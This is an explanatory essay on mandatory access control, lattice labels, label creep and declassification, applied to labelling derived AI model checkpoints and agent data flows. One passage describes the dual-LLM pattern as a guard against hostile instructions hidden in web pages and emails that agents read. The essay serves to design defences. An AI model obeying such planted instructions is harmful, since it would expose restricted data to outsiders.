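# Label Creep, Declassification and the Sensitivity of Derived Model Checkpoints

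## Sensitivity labels, lattices and model checkpoints

An AI laboratory that trains a very capable model soon has many other files to guard. Its engineers make a version for chat, a compressed version for cheaper hardware, a smaller, faster model that imitates the original, and experimental combinations with other models. If only a handful of staff may copy the original, the laboratory has to decide who may copy each of the hundreds of files derived from it.

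Designers of military computer systems addressed a similar problem with documents in the 1970s by using sensitivity labels. A sensitivity label is a mark on a file or running program that records how restricted its contents are and that users cannot change at will. The system also marks as secret anything a program computes from a secret file. Applying this practice to AI models gives the provenance rule, under which a derived model takes the combined label of everything that went into it. The alternative is the capability rule, under which the label depends on what the model can do, regardless of what went into it. The two rules differ in how they label small, weakened or specialised descendants of a restricted parent, which are often the files a laboratory would most like to share.

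### Labels that users cannot change

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually known as the Orange Book, established much of the vocabulary. Its *Glossary* defines a sensitivity label as a piece of information that represents the security level of an object and describes the sensitivity of the data in it. An object is anything that holds information, such as a file, a directory or a page of memory. A subject is anything that makes information move, usually a running program acting for a person. People also have labels, called clearances.

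Most everyday file permissions work differently, because the owner of a file decides who may open it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two approaches by five acts: passing information on, granting one's privileges to others, changing security attributes, choosing the attributes of new files, and changing the rules themselves. In NIST's definitions, *discretionary access control (DAC)* lets someone with access to information do one or more of these things, while *mandatory access control (MAC)* forbids all five, except to "trusted subjects" whom the organisation has explicitly exempted.

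Owner-set permissions on a file do not protect copies of it. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) gives the standard example. Tom sets the permissions on a confidential file so that Dick can read it and Harry cannot. Dick copies the contents into a new file, which he owns, and gives Harry access to it. This can happen even if Dick is loyal, because Harry can give him a useful text editor that secretly makes the copy and opens it to Harry. Myers and Liskov's *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000) makes the general point that ordinary access control helps to prevent the release of information but does not control where it goes afterwards. A fine-tuned model is also a new file, owned by the engineer who made it. Under discretionary control, the engineer could open it to the whole company without changing the permissions on the original.

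The best-known mandatory scheme comes from the MITRE Corporation, where Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical treatment of security that they extended over several reports. In its usual form their model has two mandatory rules:

- No reading up: a subject may read an object only if the subject's label is at least as high as the object's.
- No writing down: a subject may write to an object only if the object's label is at least as high as the subject's.

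Tom labels his file secret, and Harry has no clearance. Dick's editor must run at secret to read the file, and anything it then writes must go into a file labelled secret or higher, so Harry can't read the hidden copy either. Nobody has to inspect the editor for hidden functions. Sandhu explains that if information could pass from something a process reads to something it writes, the system treats it as having passed.

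The second rule applies only to programs. A person with a secret clearance may write an unclassified memo by logging in at the unclassified level, because the organisation trusts its staff, but not its software, to keep secrets out of such memos. A training run is software, so a job that reads a restricted model's weights may not write a public file, even a harmless one, although a researcher who has worked with the model may write a public paper.

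Sandhu also points out that the two rules stop flows only between different labels. If Harry held a secret clearance too, they would not keep Tom's file from him.

### Dominance and join

A compartment is a topic or project for which a person needs separate permission, whatever their level. Suppose a laboratory uses four levels (public, internal, restricted and critical, in rising order) and two compartments (model weights and customer data). A label is a pair of a level and a set of compartments. With four levels and four possible sets (neither compartment, either one, or both), there are sixteen labels.

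One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. For example, (critical, {weights}) dominates (restricted, {weights}). It does not dominate (internal, {customers}), even though critical is two levels above internal, because it lacks the customers compartment. Neither of these two labels dominates the other, so they are incomparable, and a person who holds one cannot read files that carry the other.

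The join of two labels is the lowest label that dominates both. To compute it, take the higher of the two levels and the union of the compartments:

(L₁, K₁) ⊔ (L₂, K₂) = (max(L₁, L₂), K₁ ∪ K₂)

*Examples of Lattices*, from the journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives the same construction for any number of levels, numbering them so that 1 is the highest. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model labelled (restricted, {weights}) on support transcripts labelled (internal, {customers}). The result is

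(restricted, {weights}) ⊔ (internal, {customers}) = (restricted, {weights, customers}).

The new label is stricter than either of the old ones. A colleague cleared for (restricted, {weights}) could read the original model but cannot read the fine-tuned version, and neither can a more senior colleague cleared for (critical, {weights}).

A set of labels is a lattice if every pair has a join and also a highest label that both dominate. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning argued that this structure follows from what it means for information to flow. The label of a result must dominate the labels of its inputs, or a user could lower a secret number's label by adding zero to it. It should also be the lowest such label. If a file may receive secrets from two sources separately, a program could copy both into it and combine them there, so banning the file from receiving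 the combined result would achieve nothing. Denning also allowed both fixed labels, where the system refuses a forbidden write, and changeable ones, where a file's label rises with its contents, a behaviour later called a high-water mark.

Lattices grow quickly as categories are added. Sandhu describes one based on US military practice with four levels and eight categories, which gives 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels, of which only 21 were in use. Logrippo (2025), in *Security theory for data flow and access control*, regards the unused labels as a fault. In his example, a company has two analysis centres that must never see each other's results. A lattice must include a label for someone who may see both, which contradicts the policy. He proposes a plain partial order instead, in which some pairs of labels have no join.

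Logrippo's argument is strong for a filing system but weaker for AI models, because engineers combine files from different sources and the combined file needs a label. If two labels had no join, this would in effect ban combining files that carry them, which a laboratory might sometimes want. Logrippo accepts that some applications may need unique joins. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which attaches labels to the data that AI agents handle, requires joins but notes that it does not need meets, the lattice's other operation.

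*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) labels each document with the set of users who may read it, rather than with a level. Material derived from two documents may be read only by users who may read both. If Alice and Bob may read one and Alice and Charlie the other, only Alice may read a summary of both. The paper applies this rule to a model that a company fine-tunes on all its internal documents. Large models can memorise and reproduce passages of their training data, so only someone entitled to read all the documents could safely use the model, and in a large company there may be no such person. The paper therefore counts opening the model to anyone else as declassification, a deliberate release of information to a lower label. It is concerned with the privacy of training data, but the same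 calculation applies to a laboratory that is also worried about a model's dangerous skills.

### Checkpoints and how people derive them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. OECD's *balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes them as "parameters optimised during training and fine-tuning". A checkpoint is a saved file of those numbers. The checkpoint and a description of the architecture, which specifies how the numbers fit together, are enough to run the model. Six methods cover most of the ways to derive one checkpoint from another.

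Fine-tuning resumes training from a saved checkpoint on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations or medical questions. It can change every weight, usually by a little, and the new file is the same size as the original. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the weight difference, and anyone who has the original checkpoint can add this difference back to recover the fine-tuned one.

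An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how a base model behaves while the base weights stay frozen. It usually stores its change to a large weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, a rank-16 adapter stores one 10,000 by 16 matrix and one 16 by 10,000 matrix. Together they hold 320,000 numbers, about a third of one percent of the 100 million in the full matrix. An engineer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the base by addition, W_merged = W_base + ΔW. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) merges the adapter after each stage of training.

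Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a smaller set of values. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight. The rounding loses some precision. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, each round of expanding a 4-bit model to higher precision, merging in an adapter and compressing it again added a relative error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

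Pruning deletes weights that contribute little to the model's output, or removes whole neurons or layers. Engineers often train the model briefly afterward to recover lost performance.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be far smaller, have a different architecture, and start from random weights or from someone else's model. The student's checkpoint need not contain any of the numbers in the teacher's.

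Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests merges of two descendants of the same original in proportions of 50 to 50 and 25 to 75. Models can also be merged without averaging their weights. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) stacks layers from a base model and its chat version without changing the weights in each layer.

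Engineers also chain these methods. They commonly train an adapter on top of a frozen 4-bit copy of a model, as *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes in its related work, so the adapter derives from a file that was already a derivative. These family trees are now very large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and found lineages of fine-tuned models that vary widely in size and structure.

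Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four relations between a model and its base: fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy and merge. It does not list distillation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, and excludes models that merely share an architecture or code. That definition suits a study of who built on whose files among public downloads, but a laboratory with a secret to protect needs a wider one. In this wider sense, a derived checkpoint is a model made from another model's weights or outputs, and the original model is its parent.

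### An invented laboratory

The laboratory with four levels has a parent model, P, labelled critical. P has one trillion weights of two bytes (16 bits) each, so its checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes (TB). For simplicity, the laboratory uses no compartments, so the join of two labels is the higher level. Real laboratories name and define their security levels differently. All the figures in the table are invented, except those calculated from other figures.

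| File | How the laboratory made it | Size | Join of its inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat fine-tune | Further training of P on internal conversations | 2 TB | critical ⊔ internal = critical |
| Adapter | 5 billion added 16-bit weights, trained with P frozen | 10 GB | critical ⊔ internal = critical |
| 4-bit copy | Rounding of every weight in P | about 0.5 TB | critical |
| Distilled model | 10 billion 16-bit weights, trained on P's answers to public questions | 20 GB | critical ⊔ public = critical |
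| Merge | Average of P and a public model of the same shape | 2 TB | critical ⊔ public = critical |

The last column is the same in every row. This is expected for the 4-bit copy, which is P at lower precision. It is less obvious for the distilled model, which has one hundredth as many weights as P and may contain none of P's numbers. But under Denning's definition, information flows from one thing to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, and P's answers affected every weight the distilled model learned.

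The Bell-LaPadula rules give the same result one step at a time. The program that runs P has to read a critical file, so it runs at critical, and the text file where it saves P's answers is critical too. The training job that reads those answers must also run at critical, so the student it writes is critical. Someone cleared only for restricted work cannot open the 20 GB student, even if it is no more capable than a model anyone can download.

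The same reasoning applies to the chat fine-tune in ordinary use. The program that answers a customer's question has read a critical checkpoint, so under the two rules its reply is critical, and the customer may not see it.

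## Label creep: why labels rise and rarely fall

The rules that label a chatbot's reply critical also apply to every other file the laboratory's programs write, and over months they can raise most of them to the highest label. Engineers encountered this effect before anyone had described labels as a lattice. In 1969 Clark Weissman introduced the high-water mark in ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system (one computer serving many users at once). A user could open any file below their own security level, but the system then relabelled the file to match the highest level the user had open.

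Suppose the users of such a system share a dictionary. One user looks up a word while writing a confidential document, and the dictionary becomes confidential. A second checks a spelling for a secret report, and the dictionary becomes secret. A third consults it while assembling the daily intelligence briefing, and it becomes top secret. Someone with no clearance can no longer look up a word, although the dictionary's contents haven't changed.

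Label creep is the upward drift of labels until they exceed what the contents warrant and block useful work. In *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015) describe its end point as a label so high that the program "can no longer do anything useful".

### Why joins only go up

If a file with label L takes in data with label M, its new label is L ⊔ M, which is either L or higher. Repeating the step can't lower the label, because Denning's scheme has no operation whose result is lower than its inputs. Deleting the secret part of the file afterwards doesn't lower the label either, because the system records what went into the file but can't determine what remains.

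*APPA* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, represents part of each label as the set of people who may read the data, so combining labels can only remove readers. On a finite lattice, a label that only rises can change a limited number of times. With the four levels and two compartments of the earlier example, the longest climb has five steps, three to raise the level and two to add the compartments. The label is then at the top and can rise no further.

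Labels sometimes fall without anyone's permission. If a program overwrites a variable with public data, some systems lower the variable's label, since the old contents are gone. This helps with short-lived variables but not with logs, databases and other files that accumulate data.

Some systems attach a label to the whole running program. LIO, a Haskell library that Buiras and colleagues extend, gives each computation a floating "current label" that covers all the data the program holds. When the program reads data labelled M, its current label L rises to L ⊔ M. From then on, it may write only to places whose labels dominate the new one. After reading a single secret, it can't send even the number 42 to a public channel, whether or not the number has anything to do with the secret.

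High labels can spread quickly. Suppose 5 percent of a system's files are high, the rest are low, and each job reads 20 files chosen independently. A job's output stays low only if all 20 inputs are low, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. So about 64 percent of outputs are high after one round. If each job in a second round reads 20 of those outputs, the probability of a low output is 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 800 million.

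In general, if a share p of the original files is high and each job reads n inputs, the share still low after r rounds is (1 − p) raised to the power nʳ. The exponent grows so quickly that reducing the number of secrets buys only a little time:

| High files at the start | Inputs per job | High after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 64% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
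| 5% | 5 | 23% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2% | 33% | 99.97% |

Real jobs don't choose their inputs at random. If all the high files belong to one project, and only that project's jobs read them, everyone else's files can stay low for years. But once a file that everybody uses, such as a shared dictionary, is high, every job that reads it is high too, and the whole system can become high in a single round.

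### Branches and memory

Information can also move without being copied. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, give the example of a program that compares a password with the word "topSecret", sets a variable called gotIt to true if they match, and then sends gotIt over the network. When they match, the recipient learns the password although the program never sent it. This is an implicit flow, in which a secret affects what a program does next. To catch it, a system has to raise the label of everything the program writes inside a branch that depends on a secret, even constants.

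If the password is something else, the program skips the branch and gotIt stays false. The recipient still learns from the skipped branch that the password isn't "topSecret". Staicu and colleagues call this a hidden implicit flow.

It would be convenient to raise labels only in runs where the program enters the secret branch. Buiras and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit this with a program of four steps. It uses a secret h, which is true or false, and two public variables, l and tmp:

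1. Set l to true.
2. Set tmp to false.
3. If h is true, set tmp to true.
4. If tmp is false, set l to false.

If h is true, the third step changes tmp and raises its label. The fourth step then does nothing, so l stays true. If h is false, the third step does nothing, tmp stays public, and the fourth step sets l to false. In both cases l equals the secret but still has a public label. To close this gap, a system must either raise tmp's label whichever way the branch goes or stop the program. Labels therefore have to rise even in runs where the program wrote nothing inside the secret branch.

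The same logic applies to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as search or email. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one request to the next, gives each step the join of its inputs' labels and the label of the conditions that led to it. If an agent reads a critical file to decide whether to send a routine email, the email is labeled critical.

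Persistent memory makes label creep worse. A script that starts afresh every night begins with a low label, but an agent with persistent memory keeps the labels of whatever it has read. If the agent reads one critical file in March, everything it writes in April gets a higher label.

Attempts to make labels easier to use can also add to label creep. Buiras and colleagues give LIO an automatic upgrade for stored values whose labels can change. Just before a program reads a secret, the system raises the labels of all the stored values that the program would otherwise lose the right to change. The programmer no longer has to work out which labels to raise, but Buiras and colleagues acknowledge that all of these labels may end up too high. They therefore add a version that raises only the labels of values the programmer has listed.

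### Creep in a training pipeline

In the invented laboratory, an evaluation job runs the critical parent model P on 1,000 test questions and writes P's answers and score to a log. To study how P works, a researcher saves an activation dump, a file of the intermediate numbers P computes as it processes text. Both jobs read P's weights, so both files are critical.

Overnight, another job collects the scores of 20 models, including P, into a dashboard. The dashboard is labelled critical too. The staff who plan hardware purchases can no longer open it, although they are free to use the other 19 models.

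A script then reads the dashboard to work out which kinds of web page make good training data, and filters a public text collection to train a small new model. The script has read a critical file, so the filtered text is critical, even though every page in it is public. The small model is critical as well, though it contains none of P's weights and was not trained on any of P's answers. Oddly, an engineer who had read the dashboard could have logged in at a lower level and typed the same filter settings by hand.

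Some of these labels are better justified than others. The activation dump may be terabytes in size and could reveal a great deal about P. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries just under 10 bits of information. The join gives both files the same label because it doesn't depend on how much information passed.

### Measurements of label creep

Staicu and colleagues measured creep in 56 JavaScript programs, each with at least one known security problem. They marked certain data sources in each program as sensitive, then ran it on inputs that triggered the problem and on others that exercised more of the code. Their label creep ratio is the share of a program's writes to variables and fields that stored a sensitive value. The ratio rose steadily during most runs, and its maximum averaged 20 percent. They consider this relatively low and attribute it to their narrow policies,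 which mark only the sources behind known problems. A laboratory that labels every file would start with many more sensitive sources.

The ratio also depended on which flows the system tracked. When it tracked only copies, the ratio was 45.4 percent smaller than when it also tracked the branches a program enters. Adding hidden flows, which come from branches the program skips, made almost no further difference.

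The additional tracking caught few more problems. Following copies was enough to detect every vulnerability in the server-side programs. Only some of the browser programs, which secretly identify users or find out which sites they have visited, required tracking branches. Staicu and colleagues suggest that this is because the server programs contain honest mistakes, while the browser programs may be malicious. They chose the 56 programs for close study and don't claim that the programs represent JavaScript in general.

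A provenance rule for checkpoints must also specify which flows count. Merging P's weights into another model is like copying, while using P's scores to choose the other model's learning rate (the size of its training steps) is more like an implicit flow. If the JavaScript result also holds for checkpoints, a laboratory that trusts its engineers would lose little by ignoring the learning rate and would avoid much label creep, but one worried about a malicious insider would have less reason to ignore it.

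In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep among groups of AI agents without running a language model. Each simulated task consists of 4 to 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulator divides the calls among the agents and marks some calls as sources of a high label. An agent that receives high-labelled material, or just passes it on, stays high for the rest of the task because nothing in the simulation can lower a label.

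Over more than 9,000 tasks, Gregory and colleagues counted the share of tool calls that either introduced a high label or ran under one. They used this share as a stand-in for lost usefulness. They compared different ways of connecting the agents with an ideal baseline, in which agents have exactly the direct links that the task requires. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the extra loss compared with the baseline was:

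- about 5 percentage points for a star, where messages pass through a central agent
- about 4 points for a hierarchy, where they pass through managers and a supervisor
- about 3 points for a ring, where each agent is linked to two neighbours

A mesh, which links every agent to every other, did as well as the baseline. In general, messages that pass through fewer agents leave their label on fewer agents. Density, the share of possible links that exist, had a rank correlation of −0.96 with the loss. Ranking the networks from densest to sparsest therefore almost perfectly ranks them from smallest loss to largest, but this result comes from only nine networks, five of them random.

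Using more agents reduced the loss, since each agent's memory is separate. It also increased the number of links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss in every type of network.

As a compromise, Gregory and colleagues suggest a random network in which each possible link exists with a probability of 30 percent, which on average needs 70 percent fewer links than a mesh. However, the simulator kept drawing networks until it found one that connected all the agents, and the resulting five-agent network had 70 percent of the possible links, only 30 percent fewer than a mesh. Its good performance is therefore weak evidence of how sparse networks perform.

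Because labels follow fixed rules, ten million simulated runs per network can show how they spread more thoroughly than any trial with real agents. But the simulation can't show how much work would fail, because a call that runs under a high label still succeeds if its destination may receive high data, and because real tasks are not random graphs. Gregory and colleagues leave tests on real workloads to future work. Their firmest result is that some loss remains even in the ideal baseline. This follows almost directly from the rules, because if a call needs the output of a sensitive call, its label has to rise however the agents are connected.

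### When a higher label is justified

Labels should sometimes rise as data accumulates. One engineer's travel booking reveals almost nothing, but a year of bookings for a whole team could reveal the site of an unannounced data centre. If each booking is labelled internal, the full collection might need to be labelled restricted. Security specialists call this aggregation.

Joins don't account for aggregation. The join of internal and internal is internal, whether there are two bookings or two million, so the label on a large collection can be too low for its contents. Creep makes labels too high, and a system that relies on joins alone can have both problems, with the top secret dictionary and the internal travel archive stored on the same disk.

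To tell the two apart, someone has to consider what a reader could learn from the file, regardless of where it came from. A reader of the dictionary learns how to spell, while a reader of the travel archive learns something that no single booking shows. A model trained on many of another model's answers may be a case of aggregation, if each answer is harmless but together they teach a restricted skill. Its critical label would then be right, although the join would have given the same label to a student model that learned nothing important.

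### What over-labelling costs

A label that is too high directly blocks work. The hardware planners can't see their dashboard, and the monitoring system stops harmless programs. It also weakens security indirectly. If nearly everything is critical, nearly everyone needs critical clearance to do their job, and many more people can then read P itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which each piece of data carries every label and tracking them is no longer useful.

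Governments have long had this problem with paper documents. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 2001 attacks on the United States, concluded in 2004 that security requirements encouraged over-classification and excessive compartmentalization of information between agencies. That year Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classification decisions were over-classifications. Congress found in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 that over-classification interferes with information sharing, raises the cost of security and needlessly limits public access to information.

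Haave's figure was a rough estimate given under questioning, not the result of an audit. People also over-classify for reasons unrelated to joins, such as caution or the wish to avoid embarrassment. Still, one part of the American system closely resembles a join. Officials who summarise or quote classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, and most US classification decisions are of this type.

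### Remedies that lower no label

A system can reduce creep without lowering any label if it keeps high data away from work that doesn't need it. The laboratory could split the pipeline's dashboard job in two. One job would read P's log and write a critical panel, while the other would read the remaining 19 logs and write a panel that the hardware planners may open. *SPA* does something similar when an agent displays its results, checking each item separately and withholding only those the user may not see.

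*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's working context can quickly become too restrictive, and describes the dual-LLM pattern. In this pattern, one language model plans the task and calls the tools, while a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted material. The planner can pass the second model's output to a tool without seeing it, so the planner's label doesn't rise. The pattern was designed mainly to protect agents from hostile instructions hidden in web pages and emails, but it can keep secrets out of the planner's context in the same way.

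Separation stops helping when the next step depends on the hidden contents. If a planner must choose between two actions based on what a critical file contains, it has to read the file or an answer derived from it, and either one raises the planner's label.

LIO's toLabeled command provides separation within a single program. The program chooses a label for the result in advance and runs part of its work in a separate context. Inside that context, the current label may rise, but not above the chosen label. When the work ends, LIO restores the old current label and returns the result sealed under the chosen one. The dashboard job could use this to read P's score, store it as a sealed critical value, and then write an internal table of the other 19.

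The sealed value keeps its restrictions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies toLabeled to agents that call other agents, and there too the calling agent can't inspect the result without raising its own label. Buiras and colleagues add that LIO prohibits toLabeled in programs that run several computations at once. In such programs, one computation may be able to detect when another finishes, and the time taken can reveal a secret.

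#### Separate modules for separate data

Data is hard to separate in a trained model because training mixes all of it into the same weights. One answer is to keep restricted documents out of the weights. Wutschitz and colleagues compared several designs on two collections of scientific articles. A model that looks up documents when a user asks a question, and searches only those the user may read, offered the best combination of usefulness and flexibility. Training a separate model for each user also kept the data apart but did not scale to many users.

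Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, keep the restricted data in the weights but divide the weights into modules. They freeze a model trained on public data, then train one adapter, called an expert, for each security domain, such as the files of one project. When a user sends a request, the system selects the most relevant experts, usually three, from those the user may access and blends their outputs. Training a separate model for every combination of permissions would be impractical, since 50 domains have over 10¹⁵ possible combinations.

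The selection step also needs protection. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models learn which expert to use from all their training data, so the choice of expert could reveal something about data the user isn't allowed to see. Tiwari and colleagues therefore compare the request only with the domains the user is allowed to access.

They tested the design with two older language models, GPT-2 on 50 Reddit forums and OPT on 79 code repositories, treating each forum or repository as a domain. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table shows the reduction compared with the public model for a user with access to every domain:

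| Data | Separate experts | One model trained on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | about 38% | 48% |
| Code repositories | 44–62%, depending on the language | about 75% |

So separation lost some of the benefit of the restricted data but kept most of it in many cases. The benefit was small for users with little access, with an average reduction of 11.5 percent for those who could use one forum. The design added at most 1.9 percent to response time and 13 percent to the memory used on each processor. Those figures assume that three experts run in parallel on three processors, so the total computation is about three times as high. Merging the selected experts' weights into one set avoids the extra computation but lowers the reduction on the forum data from 38 to 29 percent.

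The method depends on a public base model. If the laboratory used P as the base, every answer would come partly from P's weights and would be critical no matter which experts the user could access. The method also sorts training data by who may read it, so it doesn't help with a dangerous skill a model has learned from public text.

#### Counting only the inputs that mattered

Another approach is to pass on only the labels of the inputs that affected an output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, their method identifies the messages that influenced a model's response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response is comparably useful and can carry a lower label. For example, if an agent has a critical file and a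 public manual in its context, and the user asks only about the manual, the answer can be public.

Generating the response again is important because the model then writes the final text without access to the critical file. A small leak remains, though, because the system consulted that file when deciding whether it mattered. An observer can therefore infer from a public label on the answer that the file did not matter, much like the skipped branch in the password program. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out a more practical gap, which is that the method computes labels but enforces no privacy checks based on them.

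*GIF* (2026) measures how much information each stretch of the input passes to the output, rather than treating this as a yes-or-no question. It makes small changes to the numbers that represent each stretch and records how far the probabilities of different outputs shift. If they barely shift, the stretch passes on little information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three directions for research: graded labels of this kind, removing inputs to see what changes, and tracing information through the model's internal workings. It concludes that, for now, the only safe assumption is that a language model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

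If a system ignores flows below some threshold, it lets a little restricted information through at a lower label. Even with a graded measurement, someone has to judge how much is acceptable.

Influence is also much easier to test for a prompt than for a checkpoint. Removing one message and asking a language model again may take a few seconds, but removing P's answers from a student's training data and retraining the student can cost as much as the original run. If the new student is just as good, the laboratory can use it and give it a lower label within the rules. If it is worse, the original student depended on P, and only declassification can lower the original student's label.

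## Declassification and the trusted downgrader

Declassification, also called downgrading, lets a laboratory release information at a lower label. The laboratory can use it for the student model that learned from P, the chat reply that no customer may see, and the dashboard that the hardware planners can't open. The person or program authorised to declassify is called a trusted downgrader. It must be trusted because the rule against writing down doesn't apply to it, and so can't prevent its mistakes.

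### Why useful systems have to leak

Noninterference is the condition that nothing visible at a low label depends on anything at a high label. To test a program for it, run the program twice with the same public inputs and different secrets. If someone who sees only the public outputs can tell the runs apart, the program fails. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, give a formal version. In simplified notation, a program c satisfies noninterference if, for any two starting memories M₁ and M₂,

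low(M₁) = low(M₂) implies view(c, M₁) = view(c, M₂),

where low(M) is the public part of a memory and view(c, M) is everything a public observer sees when c runs on it.

Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, prefer a knowledge-based definition because a real observer sees one run rather than two. They ask which secrets the observer can rule out after seeing the output, and under noninterference the observer can't rule out any.

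Almost no useful system satisfies noninterference. Suppose a cash machine holds the PIN 4821 and a thief tries 1234. When the machine refuses, the thief can rule out 1234. Under noninterference, the machine would have to respond the same way whether the guess was right or wrong. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* gives two other examples of systems that have to release some information: a database that publishes an average salary, and a shop that hands over secret information once the buyer has paid.

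Two averages can together reveal a salary that neither reveals alone. If ten employees earn 60,000 on average, and the average rises to 61,000 when an eleventh joins, the newcomer earns 11 × 61,000 − 10 × 60,000 = 71,000.

Benchmark scores fail the test for the same reason. If P's score didn't depend on its weights, every model would get the same score, and it would be uninformative. P's replies to customers also depend on its weights, so a laboratory that sells access to P can't avoid releasing some information about P and has to decide how to limit what it releases.

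### Relabelling and copying

Broberg and colleagues distinguish two meanings of declassification. Relabelling replaces the label on an existing object, as when an official crosses out "secret" on a folder and writes "unclassified". Everything in the folder becomes available, including anything the official overlooked. In a copying release, a special operation computes a new item from the original and gives the new item a lower label, while the original keeps its own. The laboratory makes a copying release when it publishes P's score, because the score becomes public while P stays critical.

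Broberg and colleagues describe a copying release as persistent but not permanent. People can keep reading the copy, but if someone deletes it, they are not allowed to make another from the original. This works inside a system that enforces labels, but deleting the copy from the laboratory's servers achieves little if outsiders have already downloaded it.

Lowering the label on a derived checkpoint can count as either a relabelling or a copying release. For the distilled student's own file, it is a relabelling, since all 10 billion of its weights become available. For P, it is a copying release, since P stays critical and only what training passed on to the student gets out. Someone who thinks of it as relabelling will want to know what the student can do, while someone who thinks of it as copying will want to know how much of P the student contains. The capability rule and the provenance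 rule differ in much the same way.

### Four questions about one release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the research on declassification by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. The table applies them to P's score on the 1,000 test questions.

| Question | The laboratory's rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
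| What | One whole number from 0 to 1,000, for one fixed set of questions | An engineer publishes P's full answers with the score |
| Who | The head of evaluations approves, and only her team can change the questions or the grading | An outside contractor decides what the score measures |
| Where | One small release program may copy from critical to public | Any evaluation job can post its results |
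| When | Once, after the laboratory has announced P | Rivals follow P's progress during training |

A declassification policy that limits what is released can still fail if it doesn't control who chooses the released information. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may record at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. Because the policy doesn't restrict who picks the digits, an attacker can collect a 16-digit number in four purchases by asking for a different four each time. Similarly, an engineer who could choose the test questions could publish 1,000 scores on one question each, which together would show exactly which questions P gets right.

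"Where" can refer to a place in the code or to a step between labels. In the second case, information may flow from a high label to a declassifier label, and from there to a low label, but never directly from high to low. Computer scientists call this security condition intransitive noninterference, because permission for each of the two steps doesn't imply permission for the direct flow. The laboratory could create a "release desk" label of this kind, which would force every public number about P to pass through the release program.

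"When" often means "after some other event", such as a payment or a product launch. It can also refer to computing time, as in some definitions that accept a system if extracting the whole secret would take an attacker impractically long.

Broberg and colleagues object that the four questions are not of the same kind. In their view, "what" is largely independent of the other three, while "where" and "when" often coincide. The table shows some of this overlap, since a release program that runs only after the launch limits both where and when data is released. The questions are still useful as a checklist because each gap in the last column is a different failure.

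### Ten bits and 16 trillion bits

Sabelfeld and Sands treat "how much" as a simplified form of "what". P's score reveals at most log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits about the model on average, while the 2 TB checkpoint holds 16 trillion bits. At ten bits a day, collecting that many would take more than four billion years.

This limit is valuable because it doesn't depend on understanding P or trusting the evaluation software. Even a malicious program can't leak more than ten bits by reporting a number from 0 to 1,000, provided it has no other way to send signals, such as choosing when the number appears.

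This limit is an average, and a single lucky result can reveal more. A random four-digit PIN holds about 13.3 bits. The answer to one guess is yes or no, so it reveals at most one bit on average. A wrong guess rules out one PIN in 10,000 and reveals only about 0.00014 bits, but a right guess reveals all 13.3. Small releases also add up, and Sabelfeld and Sands note that a policy that only allows comparing a secret with a guess can in principle reveal the entire secret, although slowly.

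Counting bits doesn't measure harm. The 13 bits of a PIN may be enough to empty a bank account. Whether P can carry out a particular dangerous task is a single bit, and a hostile government might value it more than a gigabyte of P's advice on spelling.

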